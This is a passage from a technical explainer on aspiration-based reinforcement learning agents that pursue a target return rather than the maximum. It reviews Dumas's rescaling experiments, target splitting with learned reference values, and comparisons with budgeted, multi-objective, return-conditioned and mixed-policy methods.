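In a bandit, where the agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and its choice affects only the payout, the expected return rises linearly with λ, so a λ of ½ gives a return halfway between the lowest and the highest. The relationship is no longer linear once actions influence which state comes next. In the two-step environment with an expected return of 20λ², the agent reaches the second state with probability λ and earns 20λ there on average. To average a return of 10, it needs a λ of about 0.71. If one more choice of the same kind came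 first, the expected return would be 20λ³, and a λ of ½ would yield 2.5 out of a possible 20.

To reach a chosen return with this agent, a designer would have to measure the curve separately in each environment. A λ below 1 rules out strict maximizing, but the designer can't tell from λ alone how close to the maximum the agent will come.

### Rescaling with three learned functions

The next agent holds a target return and converts it at every step. Dumas called the conversion aspiration rescaling, and the planner's rule of keeping the same relative position grew out of it. The agent learns three functions at once:

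- Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a and then follows its own policy.
- Q_high(s, a) is the same, except that the agent takes the action with the highest Q in the next state before it returns to its own policy.
- Q_low(s, a) is the same with the lowest Q in the next state.

The agent mixes actions so that their average Q equals its target, which means that Q(s, a) serves as the target for action a. It then computes

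λ = (Q(s, a) − Q_low(s, a)) / (Q_high(s, a) − Q_low(s, a))

and takes the same relative position between the lowest and highest Q in the next state. Suppose the apple robot currently flips a coin at the market. Then the bus has a Q of 3, a Q_low of 2 and a Q_high of 4, so λ is ½ and the target at the market is 4.5.

The robot has to learn Q_high and Q_low separately, because deriving them from Q would require the probabilities of the next states. Learning then becomes circular, because Q, Q_high and Q_low determine λ, and λ affects how the robot behaves and what it learns next. To keep λ from swinging between very low and very high values, Dumas's agent can blend each new λ with the previous one when it updates its estimates. A smoothing factor μ sets the proportions.

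### The experiments

Dumas tested these agents in three environments:

- *Iterated bandit.* The agent picks one of several arms for a fixed number of rounds. Each arm pays a certain amount plus random noise, and the agent observes only which round it is in.
- *Boat race.* On a small grid, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point for any other move. The best policy is to go round and round the course.
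- *Empty grid.* The agent has to cross an empty room to a goal square by turning and moving forward. It gets a single reward on arrival, 1 − 0.9 · (steps taken / maximum steps), or nothing if it runs out of time.

The agents were deep Q-networks, which use a neural network in place of the table used in simple Q-learning. Dumas scaled the rewards so that the maximizing policy has a return of 1, and generally averaged the results over 10 training runs, each evaluated 100 times.

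With a fixed λ, the return was linear in λ in the bandit, as the theory predicts. In the boat race it looked quadratic. The curve also seemed quadratic in the empty grid, but the results were noisy and the return dropped at λ = 1, where it should have been highest.

For agents with a target return, Dumas compared rescaling with subtraction using a parameter ρ. At ρ = 0 the agent subtracts each reward from its target, at ρ = 1 it rescales, and in between it blends the two updates. Dumas trained agents with ten different targets for each combination of ρ and μ. The error was the root mean square difference between the average return and the target, so a perfect agent would score 0.

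Subtraction was more stable. A small ρ was crucial for a low error, while the effect of μ was hard to predict.

One problem in the bandit was that the rescaling agent underestimated what it could reach. If its target was 10 and its highest estimate was 6, it based its next target on 6 and lost the remaining 4. Dumas changed the rule so that the agent adds this shortfall to its next target. But early in training nearly every target exceeded the estimates, so the corrected agent picked the maximizing action.

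The training curves in the bandit show that the agent therefore began each episode by maximizing, whatever its target, and overshot. Later in training, it learned to avoid reward towards the end of each episode, which brought its average return down to roughly the target. This is a success by the error measure, which uses only average returns. But maximizing and then avoiding reward is the kind of extreme behaviour that aspirations were supposed to prevent. The experiments didn't measure how moderate the agents' actions were.

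### Training the bounds separately

Dumas and Heitzig realized that the agent can first learn two suitable value functions, one below the other, to use as Q_low and Q_high, and then get Q for any target by clipping, as the planner does. These functions don't have to come from the agent's own policy, just as the planner's intervals don't have to come from the minimizing and maximizing policies.

Two agents with fixed values of λ, one lower and one higher, can supply the bounds. A fixed relative target could not hit a chosen return, but it can set these limits. This removes the circularity because each bounding agent learns on its own. The user can also change the target without retraining anything.

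After 100,000 training steps in the bandit and the boat race, both bounding agents had settled on their final policies, but their value estimates were still too low, and rescaling did worse than subtraction. After a million steps, rescaling had caught up with subtraction, whose results had not changed. In the empty grid, this version performed poorly.

### Which explanations did the experiments test?

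Dumas concluded that rescaling needs accurate values, and the comparison between 100,000 and a million steps is good evidence for this. The bounding policies had already stopped changing, so more training could only improve the value estimates, and it improved rescaling but not subtraction. A cleaner test would be to give the agent exact values, which are easy to calculate for a bandit, and check that the error disappears immediately, but Dumas doesn't report doing this.

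The other explanations are conjectures:

- Dumas suspected that learning three interdependent functions at once makes training unstable. This may be true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because rescaling still lagged behind at 100,000 steps when the bounds were trained separately.
- Rescaling with poor early estimates may lead the agent to a bad strategy, which it then keeps because it explores less and less as training goes on. Dumas doesn't report varying the amount of exploration to check this.
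- In the empty grid, the lower bounding agent seemed to spend most of its time in the top left corner, while the upper one headed for the exit. Each would then have poor estimates for the states that only the other visited. Dumas proposed training both on the states that the combined agent visits, but didn't get to try it.

The results in the empty grid are weak evidence against rescaling, because the agent was also unstable there at λ = 1, where it is an ordinary deep Q-network. Dumas had no time to tune the agent's settings.

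The good results for subtraction may also depend on the environments. An agent that has received too much reward in the boat race can reduce its total by making moves that lose 1 point each, and in the bandit it can switch to an arm with lower rewards. Neither task has the irreversible windfalls that make subtraction fail. Subtraction's lead over rescaling might shrink or reverse in an environment that has them.

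### Learning the reference values

After the project switched to planning, Dima and colleagues return briefly to learning at the end of their paper. They propose learning the expected Totals of the reference policies, for instance with deep expected SARSA. This method resembles Q-learning, but the agent moves its estimate towards the reward plus the average of its estimates for the next state's actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. They say preliminary numerical experiments suggest the approach is viable for one metric, but they give no figures.

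There are reasons to expect better results than in 2023. The reference policies stay fixed while the planner pursues its target, so the circularity doesn't arise. They also don't have to perform well, since the planner can use even a clumsy policy as long as the reference simplex contains the target. But the values have to be accurate for the policy the agent actually learned, even if the designer wanted a different one.

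With several metrics, the formula for the miss stays the same, except that it has one gap for each corner of the simplex and the weights are those of the tracing map. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so the miss at one step can't exceed the largest gap, however thin the simplex is. But the misses can add up over a long episode.

Dumas's conjecture about the empty grid would also apply here. The planner may take any action as its free candidate, so it can reach states that none of the reference policies would normally visit. The training data would have to cover those states too.

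The number of learning passes looks manageable. If the search for reference policies takes as few trials as it did in the random tree environments, eight metrics would need fewer than 17 passes on average. Dima and colleagues contrast this with an earlier reinforcement learning method for convex targets, which appears to need up to the order of 1/ε² passes for an error below ε, or about 10,000 for an error of 0.01. The comparison somewhat favors their approach, because the bound for the earlier method includes the final error, while the count of 17 doesn't account for how long each pass must run before the values are accurate enough to split a target.

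Safety scores that look ahead to the end of the episode require another pass to learn the planner's own policy and values. The disordering potential also requires the transition probabilities, which an agent without a model would have to estimate.

Nobody appears to have published a later test of target splitting with learned values, for one metric or several. The 2024 call for collaborators, *SatisfIA*, described a plan to study mostly variants of reinforcement learning. The project's website still lists learning algorithms among its aims but reports no results on them.

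Other researchers still work on learning agents with aspiration levels, but for a different purpose. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) presents a deep learning agent that adjusts how widely it explores according to how close its expected return is to an aspiration level. The agent doesn't divide this target among actions and outcomes. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study bandits, where the agent has no later states to pass a target on to. Their rule values each action by its share of past trials times its surplus or shortfall relative to the aspiration level.

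One of their results still matters for target splitting. When their agent can't reach its aspiration, it never stops exploring, and in simulations it did better if it adjusted the aspiration to the evidence. The planner avoids this problem by checking that its target is feasible before it starts. An agent that learns its values can't make that check reliably until its estimates are accurate. Estimates that are too low, like those in the 2023 experiments, would make it reject targets it could meet.

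## How do older methods split targets, and what do they use the freedom for?

Economists split targets this way in the 1980s, and several kinds of learning agents also do. The methods differ in what they split, whether the new targets must average exactly to the old one or may average less, and how they choose among the valid splits.

### Promises that create incentives

Suppose an employer can see how much a worker produces but not how hard the worker tries. A long-term contract could make each payment depend on everything the worker has produced so far. *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting* (Spear and Srivastava, 1987) shows that one number can sum up this history: the promised utility, which is the utility the worker can expect from now on. In each period, the contract sets the worker's pay and a new promise for every possible level of output. Averaged over those levels, this period's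 utility plus the new promise must exactly equal the old promise.

For example, suppose the current promise is 10. This period's pay gives the worker a utility of 4, effort lowers utility by 2, and later periods count as much as this one. The worker succeeds with probability ¾ after an effort and ¼ without one. The new promises must then average 8. If the contract promised 8 after either result, the worker would gain 2 by not trying. Effort raises the chance of success by ½, so it makes up for the lost utility only if the promise after success is at least 4 higher than the promise after failure. Promises of 9 and 5 are just far enough apart, and ¾ · 9 + ¼ · 5 = 8. Promises of 10 and 2 would also work, but if extra money matters less to the worker the more the worker has, the wider gap costs the employer more. The employer therefore chooses the most profitable split among those that make effort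 worthwhile for the worker.

Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti extended the idea to several players in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990). The players might be firms in a cartel that see the market price but not each other's output. The target is a list of expected payoffs, one for each player. After each price, the players move to a new list. The new lists must average to the old one and make it worthwhile for every player to keep to the agreement.

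To find out which lists the players can sustain, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti look for a self-generating set, in which every list has a valid split into lists from the same set. They prove that if such a set is bounded, the players can sustain every list in it. The reference simplices can replace the full feasible sets for the same reason. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti also show that, under certain conditions, the players can always choose new lists from the extreme points of the sustainable set. Strong incentives come from large rewards and punishments, so extremes are useful in this theory, whereas an aspiration planner tries to avoid them.

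### Budgets divided to earn the most

In a constrained decision process, an agent maximizes its expected reward while keeping its expected cost within a budget. Boutilier and Lu (2016), in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, compute the best policy for every possible budget at once. Their main example is an advertiser who decides which ads to show to each customer. If V(s, b) is the highest expected reward from state s with budget b, then, leaving out discounting,

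V(s, b) = max over a and all b(s′) of [r(s, a) + sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, b(s′))]

subject to c(s, a) + sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · b(s′) ≤ b,

where r is the reward of an action and c its cost. The second line is consistency in expectation with an inequality. The inequality makes feasibility easy to ensure, because the agent may leave money unspent. Boutilier and Lu also assume that every state offers an action that costs nothing, so every budget of 0 or more is feasible.

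Suppose the advertiser has a budget of 2 euros for a customer, and a fair coin toss decides whether the customer is interested. The advertiser can then spend up to 4 euros. Each euro brings in 3 euros of sales from an interested customer and 1 euro from an uninterested one.

| Budget if interested | Budget if not | Expected spending | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | ½ · 6 + ½ · 2 = 4 |
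| 4 | 0 | 2 | ½ · 12 + ½ · 0 = 6 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2 |

All three splits average to the budget of 2, and the method picks the second. It gives each additional euro to the state where that euro adds the most reward. A state's probability doesn't affect the order in which states receive money, because it scales the state's expected spending and expected reward equally. This greedy rule is optimal because, if the agent may randomize, each additional euro in a state adds at most as much reward as the one before.

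If an aspiration planner's only metric is spending, and its reference policies spend as little and as much as possible, both states have the interval from 0 to 4. The target of 2 lies halfway up that interval, so the planner would choose 2 for each state.

The advertiser loses nothing by concentrating its spending, but a budget can also limit harm instead of money. A self-driving car that split an allowance for collisions by this rule would take its risks wherever they saved the most time.

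*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) adapted budgets to agents that learn with neural networks. The agent chooses the next budget together with the action, and the budget is the same whichever state follows. This suits an agent that doesn't know which states could follow, but it rules out some splits. In the example, a common budget of 2 gives sales of 4 euros. The agent could also toss a coin between common budgets of 0 and 4, but that also gives 4. It can't reach 6, because it can't set aside 4 euros only for interested customers. If uninterested customers never bought anything, a common budget of 4 would be enough. The agent prefers the cheapest of the policies with equal rewards, so it would spend nothing on these customers and 2 euros on average.

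To choose an action, Carrara and colleagues plot the expected cost and expected reward of every combination of action and next budget. They keep the upper edge of the convex hull and mix the two neighbouring points on either side of the budget β. The point with the higher cost gets the probability

p = (β − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁),

where c₁ and c₂ are the two expected costs. The one-metric aspiration algorithm mixes its under-achieving and over-achieving actions by the same formula. But an aspiration planner can use any such pair, and here reward determines the pair. Carrara and colleagues give up this control only while the agent explores. They then sometimes draw the action and the next budget at random, subject to the condition that the next budget is at most β on average. They could not guarantee that the learning procedure converges, though it did in their experiments on spoken dialogue and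 driving.

### Budgets in practice

Boutilier and Lu also tested an agent that ignores the split and subtracts what it has spent. In a small artificial advertising model with 1,000 simulated customers, they compared acting on the budget assigned to each next state with acting on each customer's remaining money. With a total budget of 1,000, the first method had an expected value of 8,210 and the second averaged 4,106. With a budget of 10,000, the figures were 18,110 and 6,329. The subtracting agent can't save money on unpromising customers to spend more on promising ones, so it misses the kind of split that was best in the coin example.

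Spending matches the assigned budgets only on average. In one run with a budget of 10 per customer, average spending was 10.01 with a standard deviation of 15.24, and about a third of the customers cost more than 10. The advertiser overspent its total budget in 13 of 30 runs, once by 11.7 per cent.

Boutilier and Lu solved this by dividing the remaining total among all customers again at every step, much as the household in the first section sets each shopping target by its current stock. The advertiser then stayed within the total in all 100 runs and earned about as much as before. This works because the customers share one pool of money, so good luck with one can make up for bad luck with another, which isn't possible for a planner with a single episode.

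These gains depend on the environment. In a model with about 452,000 states built from a real advertiser's data, the ads had little influence on what customers did. The subtracting agent earned almost as much as the agent with assigned budgets (112,879 against 113,358 at one budget level). Dividing the remaining budget again at every step reduced the value to 99,236.

Researchers still use budgets that change along the way. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), on learning safe behaviour from recorded data, adds such a budget to the state and identifies the feasible pairs of state and budget, those in which at least one action still fits the budget. This corresponds to checking that a target lies in the feasible set, except that a budget has only an upper limit.

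### Following a chosen trade-off

An agent with several objectives may have no fixed rule for trading them off. It can first compute its Pareto-optimal vectors, which are lists of expected returns, one per objective, that no policy can improve on in one objective without doing worse in another. A user then picks one vector, and the agent has to act so that its expected returns equal that vector.

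Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, subtract an action's average immediate reward from the target to get the target for the next step. Their agent stores this reward for every action, separately from the vectors it can still reach afterwards. In their example, a user chooses the target (2.2, 0.4). The first action has an average reward of (0.2, 0), so the agent next looks for (2.0, 0.4) and finds it under exactly one of the three available actions. Without randomness in the environment, each step has only one next state, so the remaining target doesn't need to be divided among outcomes.

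If the next state is random, a relaxed rule has the agent take the action whose vector comes closest to the target. In a test on a grid where 5 per cent of moves went in a random direction, the agent's average return approached the chosen vector when it followed that vector repeatedly. The rule may have worked there because a stray move on a grid usually leads to a place with similar options.

Keeping the same target in every next state fails when those states differ too much. *On Following Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Roijers, Röpke and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the user has chosen (5, 5). The first action leads with equal probability to one of two states. The agent can get (10, 0) or (4, 4) in one state, and (0, 10) or (4, 4) in the other. If it keeps aiming for (5, 5), the closest option in both states is (4, 4), which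 is worse in both objectives. To average (5, 5), it has to aim for (10, 0) in one state and (0, 10) in the other.

Finding such a combination is hard because their agents are not allowed to randomize, so they must pick one stored vector for each possible next state. With A actions, at most P vectors per action and X possible next states, there can be up to (A · P)^X combinations. For 3 actions, 10 vectors and 7 next states, that is about 22 billion, and the agent must search again at every step.

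Roijers and colleagues compared two remedies on two small random environments. One was a local search, which improves a combination by changing one vector at a time and can restart from other random combinations. The other was a neural network trained during planning, when the computer already knows which vectors make up each combination. They measured the largest shortfall in either objective, averaging returns over 200 episodes:

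| Environment | Local search with restarts | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 states, 4 next states per action | shortfall 0, 15.2 seconds per episode | shortfall 0.05, 0.1 seconds per episode |
| 20 states, 7 next states per action | shortfall 0.32, 7.1 seconds per episode | shortfall 0.04, 0.1 seconds per episode |

They recommend the network, which was fast and nearly right in both cases but comes with no guarantee for any particular target.

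Randomizing makes the search unnecessary. In the example with two states, an aspiration planner could use three reference policies. The first gets (10, 0) and (0, 10), which average to (5, 5). The second gets (10, 0) and (4, 4), for an average of (7, 2), and the third gets (4, 4) and (0, 10), for an average of (2, 7). The target (5, 5) then has all its weight on the first policy, and the tracing map immediately gives the right split. The target (4.75, 4.75) has the weights ½, ¼ and ¼, which give

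¾ · (10, 0) + ¼ · (4, 4) = (8.5, 1) in one state and

¾ · (0, 10) + ¼ · (4, 4) = (1, 8.5) in the other.

Finding the weights means solving three linear equations, regardless of the number of next states. But to meet the new targets, the planner has to choose at random in both states.

Some users can't accept lotteries. Van Moffaert and Nowé give a medical example in which one treatment is effective but has severe side effects, and another is mild but weak. A lottery between them may have a good average and still be unacceptable for each individual patient. Avoiding the lottery for such users requires the search over combinations.

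### Asking a network for a return

A decision transformer is a sequence model, a type of neural network also used for text. It learns from recorded episodes to predict which action came next, given the state and the return that followed. To use it, someone enters a desired return. After every step, the program lowers this number by the reward just received.

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) extends the approach to several objectives, with a simpler network. Its inputs are the state, the desired return for each objective and the desired number of remaining steps. The agent collects its own episodes, and each step becomes a training example that pairs the return that followed with the action taken. The method found all ten best trade-offs in a standard test where a submarine weighs fuel against treasure, and it was also tested with up to nine objectives. In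 use, the agent always takes the action the network rates most likely. Reymond and colleagues want to avoid randomizing for a reason similar to the one in the medical case, since the managers of a reservoir would not want a policy that might completely drain it.

Subtraction can fail after a windfall, as Dumas's example showed. When outcomes are random, training adds another problem. A network that has learned its data perfectly chooses an action a with probability

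P(a | s, R) ∝ π_data(a | s) · P(R | s, a),

where R is the desired return and π_data is the policy that collected the data. The last factor is the chance that the action yields exactly R, which has little to do with its average. Suppose one stall at a fair pays 5 or nothing with equal probability, and another pays 10 or nothing. The second stall pays 5 on average, but only the first has ever paid exactly 5. A network asked for 5 therefore always picks the first stall and gets 2.5 on average.

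Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba described this failure in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). They proposed grouping recorded episodes so that the groups don't depend on luck, then training on each group's average return instead of each episode's return. In their experiments, including the puzzle game 2048 and Connect Four against a random opponent, the returns achieved then matched the requested returns much better. Using averages brings the method closer to aspiration propagation, where targets are also averages over luck. In an environment without randomness, the chance of a return is always 0 or 1, so the problem disappears.

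### Mixing whole policies

Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, have the same goal as Dima and colleagues. Their method, called ApproPO, divides the target set only once, at the start of an episode. It builds a collection of policies in repeated rounds:

1. It holds a list of weights λ, one for each metric, that points in the direction in which the policies so far have missed the target set.
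2. An ordinary learning algorithm trains a policy on the single reward −λ · z, where z is the list of measurements at each step. This policy pulls the average back towards the set.
3. The method estimates the new policy's expected totals by running it, and adjusts λ slightly.

After T rounds there are T policies. Before each episode, the agent draws one of them at random and follows it to the end.

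The resulting average misses the target set by at most

(M + ε₁) / √T + ε₀ + 2 · ε₁,

if some mixture of policies can reach the set. Here M is the greatest possible length of the list of discounted totals, ε₀ is how far each trained policy may fall short of the best one, and ε₁ is the error in estimating its totals. (The bound is for cones, a particular type of convex set, and changes slightly for others.) The √T is why an error of about 1 per cent of M takes about 10,000 rounds, far more than the simplex method's conjectured number of learning passes.

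The comparison is less one-sided in practice, because the formula gives a worst case and Miryoosefi and colleagues needed far less experience than that. They tested their method on a small grid where a rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks. The probability of hitting a rock could be at most 0.2, and the average reward had to reach a set minimum. The method met both limits after about 8,000 steps of experience in total, fewer than the number of rounds in the formula. One reason is that it stores all earlier policies and trains a new one only if none of them does well enough in the current direction.

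The formula also depends on the number of metrics only through M. In a second test, Miryoosefi and colleagues required the rover to spread its visits evenly over part of the grid, which raised the length of λ from 2 to 66. With 66 metrics, the simplex method would need 67 reference policies and, if the conjecture holds, about 133 passes to find them. Its time for choosing each action grows with the fourth power of the number of metrics, and 66⁴ is about 19 million.

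On each pass, ApproPO needs only a policy's expected totals from the start of the episode, which it can estimate by averaging over many runs of the policy, while the simplex method needs accurate values for every state and action it might visit.

Fewer passes also don't necessarily mean less experience. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates the two. Its agent first explores without any goal and then uses what it has learned to meet convex constraints, with little further experience. In an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the amount of experience needed for an error of ε with d metrics grows like

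min(d, S) · H⁴ · S · A / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore still takes four times as much experience. An agent that estimates reference values by averaging noisy samples faces the same 1/ε² growth, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The simplex method may therefore save training runs, but nobody has shown that it saves experience.

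The main difference is what happens during an episode. Once ApproPO has drawn a policy, it has no target left to split, and its average may combine very different episodes. This resembles the lottery between extreme policies, except that the drawn policies don't have to be maximizers. When the aim is just to reach the set, step 2 accepts any policy whose reward is high enough. The limit of 0.2 on hitting rocks applies to the average over the mixture, so a single policy in it may exceed the limit. Similarly, the rover can visit the grid evenly on average by taking a different narrow route in each episode.

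### What the aspiration planner does differently

| Method | What it splits | Condition on the split | What decides among valid splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised utility | expected utility of a worker or of several players | equal on average | incentives, then profit in the case of the employer |
| Budgeted processes | allowed expected cost | at most the budget on average | reward |
| Following a trade-off | one vector of expected returns | as close as possible | little choice, since few combinations fit |
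| Return-conditioned networks | desired return | equal in every episode | no choice, since the program subtracts |
| Mixed whole policies | a convex set, once per episode | average inside the set | whichever policies the training finds |
| Aspiration planner | a convex set, at every step | average inside the set | any criterion, such as a safety score |

Only the aspiration planner passes on a set of acceptable outcomes in several metrics at every step. The theory of repeated games also uses multidimensional sets, but these describe what the players can sustain, and the players still promise each other a single point. Passing on a set lets the planner settle part of a trade-off between metrics later, when it knows more about how the episode is going, whereas with a single point it would have to settle every trade-off before the first step.

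The aspiration planner's computation per step is also predictable, because it always needs just d+1 points per state and action. However, it has to reject some feasible targets, which Boutilier and Lu's exact budget method does not. In their method, the number of budget levels that matter in a state can grow exponentially with the number of remaining steps. In their small 15-state advertising model, the exact solution stored about 3,000 line segments per state and took 1,055 seconds. An approximation took 29 seconds, with an error of at most 0.21 at values of up to about 59.

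Third, an agent that maximizes reward within a budget normally has no freedom left except to choose between policies with equal reward. An aspiration planner can use its remaining freedom for other criteria, such as the safety scores.

Dima and colleagues' approach lets a user specify more than decision transformers and quantilizers do, but less than active inference does. The first two work with a single number, which is too little for many tasks. Active inference is a theory in which an agent tries to bring about a chosen probability distribution over its observations. It allows any distribution as a goal, which Dima and colleagues consider too broad to study in detail.

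They also point out that aspirations can occur inside a maximizing system. Its top level could choose subtasks that serve an overall objective and pass each one down as an aspiration set. Similarly, Boutilier and Lu's advertiser first divides its total budget among its customers and then follows a separate policy for each. Aspiration planners at the lower levels could choose cautious ways to carry out each subtask, but the top level would still be maximizing when choosing the subtasks.
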